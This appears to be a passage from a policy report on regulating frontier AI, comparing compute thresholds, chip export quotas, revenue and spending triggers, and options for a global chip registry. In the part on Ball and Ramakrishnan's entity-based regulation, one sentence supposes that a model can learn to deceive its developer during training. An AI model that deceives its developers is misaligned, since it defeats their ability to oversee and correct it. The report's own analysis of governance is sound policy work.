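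It set a much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A specialised model can be dangerous at a small scale. When researchers reversed the aim of MegaSyn, a drug-design program, it produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons agents, in under six hours. The lower threshold misses fewer models of this kind but is hard to apply. A regulator can't easily verify how much of a dataset was biological, and 1,000 H100s can reach 10²³ FLOP in three days, so counting chips would help little. Some useful biological models need so little computation that no practical threshold would catch them.

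The order also covered clusters in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. This is the combined peak speed of 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and the order did not specify which format to use, so one could also read the limit as 50,000 chips. On the 16-bit reading, a cluster of 50,000 would have gone unreported even though it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 58 days. The developer would still have had to report the run, but the government would have had no separate record of the cluster to check that report against.

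In September 2024, BIS proposed a detailed reporting rule that would have asked developers about their training plans, their safety measures and the results of attempts to make their models misbehave. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule four months later, before BIS finalized it.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. Unlike the American order, the act can also cover models below its threshold. The European Commission can designate such a model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold. *Legal Considerations* describes passing the EU threshold as sufficient but not necessary for coverage, whereas under the American order's interim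 definition it was both.

The EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP already covered GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra when the act passed in 2024. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents available in 2025. If they all worked on one training run at 40 per cent utilisation, they would pass the threshold in about four hours. The threshold can still separate large general-purpose models from small ones, but it no longer identifies the few at the frontier.

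### Chip quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set import limits by country. Close allies could import without a quota, and arms-embargoed countries were largely shut out. Every other country would have had a quota of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A government that reached a suitable agreement with Washington could double this. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also described an approval that would have let individual companies that met security standards acquire the equivalent of 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years.

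BIS had good reason to count TPP instead of chips, since newer chips can have much more computing power. The National Law Review gives Nvidia's B300 a TPP of 54,000, against 15,832 for the H100. Under a quota of 50,000 chips, a country that waited for B300s could have imported 3.4 times as much computing power as one that bought H100s. The TPP quota would have limited it to fewer than 15,000 B300s.

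The quota would have been easy to measure, since exporters already report their shipments, but a country's total is little help in working out who has the chips. Fifty thousand H100s in one cluster could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in two months, but the same chips could not easily train a frontier model if they were spread over forty companies.

Splitting purchases among companies was a more serious weakness. A customer could buy 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Thirty shell companies in the same country could therefore have bought about as much as the whole national quota without applying for a licence. The Center for a New American Security's model of smuggling relies on this kind of buyer. The exemption spared small businesses and universities a good deal of paperwork, but BIS would have had to check that the buyers using it were separate organisations.

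None of this was properly tested, because BIS did not enforce the rule. In November 2026, BIS removed the small-order exemption and the special approvals for data centres, as the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

### The withdrawn draft of 2026

In late February 2026 the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft replacement with steps based on the size of an installation. The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters report, describes what each step would have required:

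- Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could have needed a licence. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter would have had to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have had to use software that stopped them from joining a larger cluster.
- Firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their government to the American one.
- Installations of up to 200,000 could also have faced visits from US export control officials.
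- For 200,000 or more, the US could have demanded security guarantees or investment in American AI data centres.

Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* adds that the draft counted Nvidia GB300 GPUs, which use the B300 chip, and that the highest step applied to one organisation's chips in one country. Naming a model avoids some of the problems with counting chips, but the steps represent more computing power than the chip counts suggest. By TPP, 1,000 GB300s equal 3,400 H100s, and 200,000 equal about 680,000. If TPP is a fair guide to training speed, a buyer just under the 100,000 step could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in nine days.

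The software condition for small buyers was the draft's most original feature. Most rules against splitting depend on discovering that several owners are really one, but this condition would have made the separate parts harder to use together, whoever owned them. It would have worked only if an owner with physical control of the chips could not remove the software, and the reports describe no test of that.

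The highest step served a different purpose from the others. A foreign company's investment in a Texan data centre does not show where its own chips are, whereas an official's visit can reveal that chips are missing. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, thought the rule could help against diversion, but objected that its licence requirements applied worldwide and might be used as leverage with allies.

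The department withdrew the draft on 13 March. CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* reported that an official said the rule had only ever been a draft, and that a former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration. Eastland (2026) reported in *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* that approvals would have depended on agreements between governments and on how much computing power each user wanted. The department had already said it would not return to the Biden system.

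### The 12-million level

In November, BIS issued a new rule with a much lower threshold of 12 million TPP, equivalent to 758 H100s or 223 B300s. Four of Nvidia's current 72-chip racks are enough to exceed it. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low", since the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much without a licence.

A threshold of 758 H100s would be very strict as a limit on frontier training, because that many chips would take more than a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and over ten years to reach 10²⁶. But BIS (2026) aimed the rule at rented access, and 758 H100s are a lot for a customer that is not allowed to buy any. A low threshold also makes the rule more laborious to evade, because an evader has to split its work across more data centres.

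Data centres can count as linked even if their only connection is digital, so Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS would treat the sites as one, and to consider whether to keep restricted customers' computing separate. The word "linked" will need interpretation, because most of a cloud company's data centres share a network.

### How quickly a fixed level goes out of date

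Estimates differ on how fast better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months, equivalent to a 2.5-fold gain each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, close to a threefold gain a year, but their 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time ran from 5 to 14 months.

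If efficiency improves threefold a year, a result that once took 10²⁶ FLOP needs, after three years,

10²⁶ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

At sixfold a year, slightly faster than the top of that interval, it needs

10²⁶ / 6³ ≈ 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

The slow end of the interval gives 1.7 × 10²⁵, which is still well below the original threshold. The plausible answers differ by a factor of more than 30.

About three years have passed since the 2023 executive order. A run that would then have occupied 100,000 H100s for 29 days would now take 1,000 H100s about 107 days at the threefold rate, or 13 days at the sixfold rate. Newer chips would shorten both times. Even MIRI's limit of 16 chips would become less restrictive over time. Those chips can perform 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, which at the sixfold rate would match a 10²⁶ FLOP run from three and a half years earlier.

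These estimates describe the past and are a poor guide to any particular year, since one discovery can bring a sudden gain. They also measure general performance, such as how well a model predicts text. The computation needed for a specific dangerous skill may fall faster or slower, and regulators have no published rate to consult.

Meanwhile, cheaper chips have the opposite effect, bringing more companies over a fixed threshold because more can afford a run of any given size. Over time, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore misses capable models that were trained efficiently and catches companies that aren't among the richest. Adding a minimum training cost can exclude those companies, but it doesn't help catch the missed models.

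Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Some regulators want to examine the most advanced models first, because nobody yet knows what those models can do. Their threshold should rise as developers train larger models. It matters less to them that others can later reproduce the same results with less computing power, because the delay gives governments time to prepare defences. A regulator might instead want to keep a known ability, such as help with making a biological weapon, out of most people's hands. It would then have to keep lowering the threshold as the ability takes less computing power to reproduce, and each cut would bring in more harmless models.

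### Reasoning models and distillation

Developers can also improve a model without a larger initial training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites fine-tuning and other additions that raise performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training computation would, at a small fraction of the cost. A regulator can allow for this by lowering the threshold. To catch every model that might match a 10²⁶ FLOP run after a 20-fold improvement, the threshold would have to be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

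Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer, move some of the computation from training to use. A user can also ask the same question a hundred times and keep the best answer. Neither method adds to the total computation used in training, so two models with the same training total can perform very differently. A threshold could also count the computation used for each answer, but developers rarely publish that figure, and it changes with every question.

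Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, causes a similar problem. The EU's method counts the computation used to generate artificial training data. But if the answers came from another company's model, the developer may not know how much computation it took to generate them, and it did not carry out the original training. Its total could stay far below 10²⁵ FLOP.

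These objections weaken training thresholds more than chip thresholds. A company that runs a reasoning model for millions of users needs many chips, and a registry counts them whatever they are used for. Counting chips also covers some misuse, since an attacker needs a lot of hardware to run thousands of copies of a model at once. It does not cover someone who needs only a few very good answers or who runs a distilled model on a single server.

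### Updating the level

Lawmakers can require a regulator to revise a threshold on a schedule. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites a survey in which US agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a fixed interval for doing so. At threefold gains a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is outdated by a factor of ten in about two years, so an annual review would seem reasonable and a five-year one much too slow. The EU has given the Commission power to amend its threshold. A US agency needs authority from Congress, and *Legal Considerations* notes that recent court decisions have made it harder for agencies to apply old statutes to new circumstances. If the threshold is written into the law itself, amending it might take years.

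Another option is to tie the threshold to a fixed year, as economists do when they adjust prices for inflation. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in "2023-level effective compute" would fall automatically as efficiency improved. But someone would have to calculate how fast efficiency was improving, and the estimates are too uncertain for companies to know whether they were over the limit. California's legislature tried a simpler version in an early draft of SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The draft also covered any model that its developer could expect to perform as well as a 10²⁶ model from 2024. This would have caught efficient models, but it would also have brought back the disputes over testing that a numerical threshold was supposed to avoid.

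A regulator could also set a relative threshold and examine every training run within, say, a factor of ten of the largest known one. This would keep the number of cases manageable however fast the industry grew. But a model could drop out of scrutiny because a rival had trained a bigger one, even though the first model was no less dangerous than before. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret.

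Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House panel on the Chinese Communist Party, proposed a relative threshold for chip exports in a letter to the Commerce Secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Under his "rolling technical threshold", the United States would sell China only chips that were at most slightly better than the best China could make in commercial quantities. BIS would set the limit from an annual intelligence assessment, using four measures it already applies: processing performance, performance density, memory bandwidth and the speed of connections between chips. The limit would keep pace with Chinese industry without a new law, so it would loosen whenever Huawei improved. Moolenaar accepts this because he wants Chinese developers to remain dependent on American hardware.

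Moolenaar recognised that a limit on each chip could fail if China bought many chips that fell below it, which he called "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". He proposed a second trigger, under which BIS would approve or refuse sales to keep China's total computing power at or below 10 per cent of America's. This would require an estimate of all the computing power in both countries, whereas the January 2026 rule on H200s, which capped shipments to China at half of those to American users, required only sales records.

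Moolenaar's total covers Chinese production and "chips sold into China" but doesn't mention smuggled chips. By Epoch AI's figures, China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, plus roughly 660,000 that were smuggled. If BIS left out the smuggled chips, China would be within the limit as long as the United States had at least 12 million H100-equivalents. If BIS counted them, the United States would need almost 19 million, nearly the whole world's stock at the time.

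## Spending, revenue and market capitalisation as triggers

Some lawmakers and researchers would rather select companies for scrutiny by their spending, revenue or market capitalisation than by the computation they use for training. Companies already record what they spend and earn, and auditors check many of the figures. Officials who could not estimate the computation in a training run can still read a company's accounts. A high enough financial threshold also exempts small firms, and it does not immediately become obsolete when training becomes more efficient.

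The drawback of financial triggers is that they measure danger less directly than chip counts do. A chip count shows what a company could train, whereas revenue may come from a business unrelated to AI, such as selling groceries. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and advises governments to choose a measure that suits the purpose of the rule. A government may want to know how the developers of the most capable models manage risks, or where large numbers of chips are, and a financial threshold that works well for one purpose can fail completely for the other.

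### Regulating developers instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should select large AI developers for regulation by a characteristic of the company, such as its research and development spending. Dean Ball wrote the paper with Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, before joining the White House science office.

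They argue that researchers disagree about how large the new risks of frontier AI are and how to measure them, so the main job of regulation, at least for now, is to help officials and the public find out. A law that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would come too late to serve that purpose. It would also discourage developers from looking for such abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law.

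Training computation avoids that problem, but Ball and Ramakrishnan consider it a poor and worsening guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, did better than many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Training computation is also hard to define. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count a run that crashed and restarted, or the learning that a model may one day do after its release. They would also have to decide whether to cover a model that took much less computation to train because an earlier AI system invented its design. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such questions can be answered, but they expect different states to answer them differently and developers to arrange their work to stay just below the threshold.

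Some risks do not come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a powerful training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold. Rules about the uses of AI would not address all these risks, because a model can learn to deceive its developer during training, before it has any users. Such rules also burden many ordinary businesses. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, could have required an employer to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.

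Companies are a steadier target for regulation. According to the paper, five to ten American firms are at the frontier, with systems that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each, and this group is likely to change more slowly than the models do. The paper compares AI with banking, where regulators supervise the whole bank because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve each drug separately because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

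Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The amount is only an illustration, and lawmakers could choose another figure, count only spending on computing, or combine spending with a training threshold. The duties could range from regular disclosures to supervision as close as that of a nuclear power station. By requiring regular disclosures, lawmakers would also avoid having to define when a modified model becomes a new one.

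One of two objections the authors raise themselves is that a developer could divide its spending among several companies so that none reaches $1 billion. They reply that American banking, labour and bankruptcy law already has ways to look through such arrangements, and that an attempt would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. This is fairly persuasive for developers, which need to be visible to attract customers and staff, but much less so for chip holders, because there are thousands of them and smugglers already buy through shell companies.

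Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried by the other objection, that dangerous abilities may spread to developers that spend far less than $1 billion. If the computation needed for a given result fell to a third each year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $37 million in three years, even if computing got no cheaper. They concede that their approach would then be insufficient and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They would still want separate rules for the largest developers, whose systems are likely to show new kinds of risk first.

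They may also overestimate how long a fixed dollar threshold would stay useful. The same firms may stay in the lead while their spending, and that of the firms behind them, rises quickly. A developer that spends $130 million and doubles its budget every year passes $1 billion after three years. Lawmakers would have to keep raising the threshold or accept that it covered many more companies than they intended.

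### The $100 million test in SB 1047

California's legislature included a cost test in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The final version covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million. The developer would have had to reasonably assess the cost using "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", according to the bill's text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024).

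By pricing all computing at cloud rates, the bill treated a developer that owned its chips in the same way as one that rented them. The result still depends heavily on the rate. For H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes

10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours.

The run costs about $139 million at $2 an hour and $90 million at $1.30, and the model is covered only if the price is above $1.44. A cloud company may charge much less per hour for a three-year contract than for a week's rental, so a developer could defend more than one "average" price.

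When the bill was before the legislature, any run above 10²⁶ FLOP cost more than $100 million, so the cost test would have made no difference at first. *Legal Considerations* explains that it would later have exempted models from the law as computing became cheaper. A state agency could have adjusted the FLOP threshold from 2027, but only a new statute or the annual inflation adjustment could have changed the cost threshold. The inflation adjustment would have exempted more models sooner, because it would have raised the cost threshold while the cost of a given run was falling.

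A separate test applied to developers that fine-tuned a covered model. They came under the bill if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $10 million. By the same calculation, that much computation takes about 21 million chip-hours, so a developer that met the compute threshold would also have spent more than $10 million unless the price fell below 48 cents per chip-hour.

### The $500 million test in three state laws

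Newsom commissioned the report by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues around the time of his veto, and the legislature passed SB 53 in 2025. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower than the vetoed bill and as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations. SB 53 also replaced the training-cost threshold with one based on the developer's revenue.

The law defines two levels of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had "annual gross revenues in excess of five hundred million dollars" in the previous year, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). An affiliate is anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer.

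Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model and report serious safety incidents. Only large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly tell the state about risks from models they use internally. A small company with a very large model therefore has some duties but is exempt from the most demanding ones.

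New York originally defined large developers by computing but later adopted California's revenue test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original imposed broad duties without being specific enough. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the amendment made this change and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's revenue wording and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

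New York also requires large frontier developers to file a statement every two years, in which privately held developers must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of the company. A chip regulator could use the same kind of information to find companies under common control, although the state's list will cover only the few developers that meet both tests.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*. The engrossed version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets the threshold at "annual gross revenues in excess of $500,000,000 in the preceding calendar year", again including affiliates. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the definitions in the three states "materially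 identical". Crossing the threshold may cost more in Illinois than elsewhere, because the engrossed version requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028.

The revenue test will matter more as models grow, because it will separate the companies that have the heavier duties from a growing number that don't. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm adds that the three laws apply to developers anywhere in the world if people in those states can use their models.

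Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, not how dangerous its models are. SB 53 reflects this by directing the state's reviewers to keep the category aimed at "well-resourced" developers. But a developer can have plenty of resources and no revenue. Suppose a new company raises $3 billion from investors, spends $2 billion of it on rented chips and trains the most capable model in the world before it has any customers. The state laws would not class it as a large frontier developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition would cover it from the first year, because planned spending counts.

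Because the test uses the preceding year's revenue, a developer whose revenue rises from $400 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 does not count as large until January 2028. A company growing that fast might release several models during a year's delay.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It must favour simple tests that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. Revenue does well on all three criteria, at least for listed companies. Research spending is harder to verify, because a company's published accounts may give a total for all research without showing how much went into general-purpose AI. The legislature also acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further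 legislation.

### What counts as spending

At $30,000 a chip, $100 million buys about 3,300 chips and $1 billion buys about 33,000. If the chips are H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed, 3,300 could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 87 days, and 33,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time. The $30,000 price is a round figure that excludes buildings and electricity, but it is close to the roughly $34,000 per GPU implied by Megaspeed's reported imports.

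Annual spending on the same 33,000 chips can vary widely depending on how the company counts it. If the company counts the whole purchase when it pays, the total is $1 billion in the first year and nothing in the second. If it spreads the cost over a useful life of five years, as accountants usually do with equipment, the total is $200 million a year. If it values the chips at a cloud price of $2 an hour each, the total is about $580 million a year. The company would exceed a $500 million threshold once under the first method, never under the second and every year under the third. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording does not specify a method.

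A developer can spend much less by renting. Using 33,000 chips for 87 days costs about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour, so a developer could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and stay far below a $1 billion research threshold, unless its other research made up the difference. The cloud company would have spent $1 billion on the chips, but as equipment for its customers rather than as AI research. Both companies could therefore be below the threshold, although between them they own the chips and train the model.

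A developer's research costs include much more than the final training run. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting all the technical work that went into a model, including abandoned versions and data the developer bought or generated. They criticise guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which would exclude discarded versions and repeated computation. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, whose Chinese developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of R1, another DeepSeek model whose outputs helped train V3.

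Casper and colleagues leave salaries and hardware purchases out of the spending they count. They would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing whether a model helps with weapons, so that developers have no reason to do less of it. This exemption is easy to abuse, because much safety work also makes a model more useful. Casper and colleagues would therefore require an itemised report that an auditor could check.

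An invented developer shows how much these choices matter. In one year it has the following costs:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Final training run, on rented chips | $140 million |
| Failed runs and abandoned versions | $210 million |
| Data, and answers bought from other companies' models | $60 million |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | $40 million |
| Researchers' pay | $350 million |
| Research on other models at a subsidiary | $250 million |

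Counting only the final training run gives $140 million. Casper and colleagues' method gives $410 million, as it adds the cost of failed runs and data but excludes salaries and safety testing. Counting all the parent company's research spending gives $800 million, and including the subsidiary raises the total to $1.05 billion. The developer exceeds $100 million under every method, but it exceeds $1 billion only if the law counts both salaries and subsidiaries. It could then fall below $1 billion again by moving some of its researchers to a product team.

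Affiliate rules cover subsidiaries but not looser partnerships. If a cloud company owns 30 per cent of a developer and supplies its chips at a discount, the two may not be under common control, and the discount reduces the developer's recorded spending. Casper and colleagues would treat formal partners on a model as one developer. They would also value computing at market prices where exact figures are unavailable, much as SB 1047 did.

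Free resources are a harder case. A developer that builds on a model another developer has released openly would not have to count the cost of making it, partly because that cost may be unknown. But a company could then publish its own half-finished model, download it and count only the cost of the remaining work. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the project began.

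They also want cost and computation to be separate triggers, so that passing either one is enough. A developer can pay people to write text, which is expensive but takes no computation, or generate it cheaply with a model, which takes a lot. If only one trigger applied, a developer could avoid it by switching from one kind of text to the other. SB 1047 instead covered a model only if it passed both thresholds, so a developer could avoid coverage by staying under either one. Its drafters worried more about covering too many companies than about missing some.

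### Market capitalisation

Market capitalisation is a company's share price multiplied by its number of shares. It is the easiest of these measures for outsiders to check, since anyone can look up a listed company's value on any trading day. But none of the AI and chip rules described above selects companies by market capitalisation, and Ball and Ramakrishnan do not mention it among their possible triggers.

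The closest model is the EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022, a competition law that imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose online platforms many businesses need in order to reach customers. A company meets the act's size test if its average market value was at least €75 billion in the last financial year, or if its EU turnover was at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three. It must also offer the same service in at least three member states, and that service must have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

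A company that meets all these tests is presumed to be a gatekeeper, but it can try to prove otherwise. In 2023 the European Commission accepted such arguments for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser, but rejected those of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ByteDance is not listed on a stock exchange, so the act uses its equivalent fair market value instead of market capitalisation. The company argued that this value came mainly from its business in China, and the EU's General Court dismissed the argument in 2024.

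A chip regulator could copy this structure by replacing the user numbers with a number of chips. Companies worth more than €75 billion with more than 16,000 H100-equivalents would come under scrutiny unless they could show, for instance, that they used the chips only for weather forecasting. The chip count would identify the activity of concern, and the market value would mainly exclude smaller companies. Excluding them makes sense in competition law, which deals with economic power, but less sense for chips, because a smaller company could train the same model with the same 16,000 chips.

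Market value can also change sharply while a company's chips and models stay the same. Observer reported that Nvidia was worth about $4 trillion in mid-November 2026, nearly $2 trillion less than at its peak in early October. Its shares had lost 29 per cent in a month and almost 9 per cent in one week. A $5 trillion threshold would have applied to Nvidia at its peak but not in mid-November.

The European method of averaging over a year reduces this effect. If Nvidia had been worth $6 trillion for ten and a half months and $4 trillion for the other six weeks, its average would have been $5.75 trillion. Nvidia is also so far above the €75 billion threshold that it would stay above it even after a fall of this size. The swings matter more for a company close to the threshold. A cloud company worth €90 billion that lost 29 per cent would be worth €64 billion.

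Bad news about a company's exports could also push its market value below the threshold just when officials most want to examine it. Nvidia's shares dropped amid the allegations about Megaspeed and fears that AI stocks were overpriced.

Many organisations that a chip regulator would want to monitor have no share price. A private company is valued only when investors buy part of it or an appraiser estimates its worth, and either figure may be out of date. A government laboratory or military computing centre may have no shares to value. A new company can buy thousands of chips before anyone knows what it is worth, and a shell company may be worth almost nothing once it has passed its chips on.

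### Seven companies under every test

The table applies each measure to the same seven cases. The chip threshold is 16,000 H100-equivalents, about the minimum for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in six months. The last column gives the result under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which impose their heavier duties only on companies with both a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue above $500 million. "Estimate" means the company has no share price, so a regulator would have to value it.

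| Company | 16,000 chips owned | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP | $1bn a year on buying chips | $1bn a year on AI research | $500m revenue | €75bn market value | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Google, a large cloud company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Estimate | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Estimate | Unclear |
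| Neocloud with 100,000 H100s | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Megaspeed | Yes | No | Yes | No | Unclear | Estimate | No |
| Large retailer | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Google meets every test, so its case does not help in choosing between them. OpenAI rents nearly all its computing power, so a test based on chips owned or bought does not cover it, but all the tests based on characteristics of the developer do. McDonald Hopkins expects the Illinois law to affect both companies.

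Nvidia easily passes the tests of general size, but these have little to do with its role in the supply chain. A regulator needs its sales records, which a direct duty on chip designers would provide regardless of the company's value. Nvidia also develops AI models, and whether it meets Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition depends on how much it spends on them, because designing chips does not count as covered research.

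DeepSeek is the hardest case. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) lists its V4 among seven frontier models, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If the $6 million reported for V3 paid for chips at $2 an hour, it bought 3 million chip-hours, or about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than half the European threshold and a twenty-fifth of the American one. The true total was higher because the figure left out R1, and V4 may have taken much more compute. But DeepSeek is a private Chinese company, so an American official would have to rely largely on what it chose to disclose. The state laws apply to DeepSeek if its models pass the threshold, but they do not make its accounts easier to check.

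The neocloud and Megaspeed are the opposite of OpenAI in that they own many chips but are not known to train large models. At $2 an hour, a neocloud that rented out 100,000 H100s all year would earn about $1.75 billion, and it would need only about 28,500 to reach $500 million. The state laws still exclude the neocloud because its customers do the training. Megaspeed's revenue is not public, but it agreed to buy about $2 billion of Nvidia chips within a year. A test based on chip purchases would have flagged Megaspeed at the start, before anyone had to find out where the chips went.

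Revenue and market value can't be used alone as triggers, because a supermarket chain with no AI chips exceeds both thresholds, as would many banks, oil companies and carmakers. A regulator that relied on either measure would spend most of its time on companies with nothing to report.

Tests that combine measures work better than single measures if the combination suits the purpose. For supervising developers, the state laws' combination of computation and revenue excludes the retailer and the neocloud but still covers Google and OpenAI. It mainly misses well-funded companies without revenue and efficient developers whose models stay below 10²⁶ FLOP. Replacing revenue with Ball and Ramakrishnan's research-spending measure would cover the first group. Allowing either research spending or training computation to trigger the law would cover more of the second, but could still miss a developer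 that spends as little as DeepSeek claims to.

To find chips, a regulator could select any company that owns or rents at least 16,000 H100-equivalents, or spends more than $500 million a year buying them. This would include Google, OpenAI, the neocloud and Megaspeed, but not the retailer. The spending test adds few companies, since $500 million buys about 16,700 chips, but it relies on financial records. A company can misreport its chips to the regulator more easily than it can hide payments from its bank, suppliers and auditor.

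Officials could therefore use spending to check a chip count. At $30,000 a chip, Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports would suggest about 150,000 GPUs, far more than Nvidia's staff found at Megaspeed's sites. An inspector with the invoices would have known that a large part of the imports needed explaining, even without a list of serial numbers.

A buyer could avoid all of these tests by splitting its orders among enough shell companies. A shell company that buys 1,700 H100s spends about $51 million, far below every money threshold in the table. A rule on affiliates would let a regulator add the purchases together if it could find out that the same people controlled all the companies.

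## Who would run a global chip registry

An investigator usually needs records from several countries to discover that the same people control thirty shell companies, and no government has them all. The chips may also cross two or three borders before anyone switches them on. A global registry would solve part of this problem. The United States could run it alone, using its hold over the supply chain, or share the work with the other countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment. States could also give the job to an international body. Which option makes sense depends on what the registry is for.

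### Export control, oversight or a halt to training

A registry for export control covers only chips that leave the United States. It has to record which country each chip is in, who owns it and, since the November 2026 rule, who rents it.

A government that wants to oversee developers needs a registry that covers domestic data centres, because the largest American developers mostly use chips at home. The registry also has to add up the chips each user controls, whoever owns them. Small errors do little harm, since a regulator that missed 1,000 of OpenAI's chips would still know that OpenAI could train a frontier model.

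A thousand missing chips would matter far more if governments wanted to halt training. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 1,000 H100s would take 29 days to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The registry would have to include small clusters and military sites, and inspectors would need a way to check what the registered chips were computing.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) explains why a halt would have to come before anyone trains a dangerous model. Even if training took 100,000 GPUs, a few could run the finished model, so inspectors would have to find nearly every machine that could hold it. Barnett, who works at MIRI, argues that slowing or steering AI development requires largely the same monitoring as stopping it, if governments want to be very sure that everyone complies. A government that relies on legal liability, or on companies' reports about their own safety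 work, has less need for such monitoring.

### A registry run by the United States

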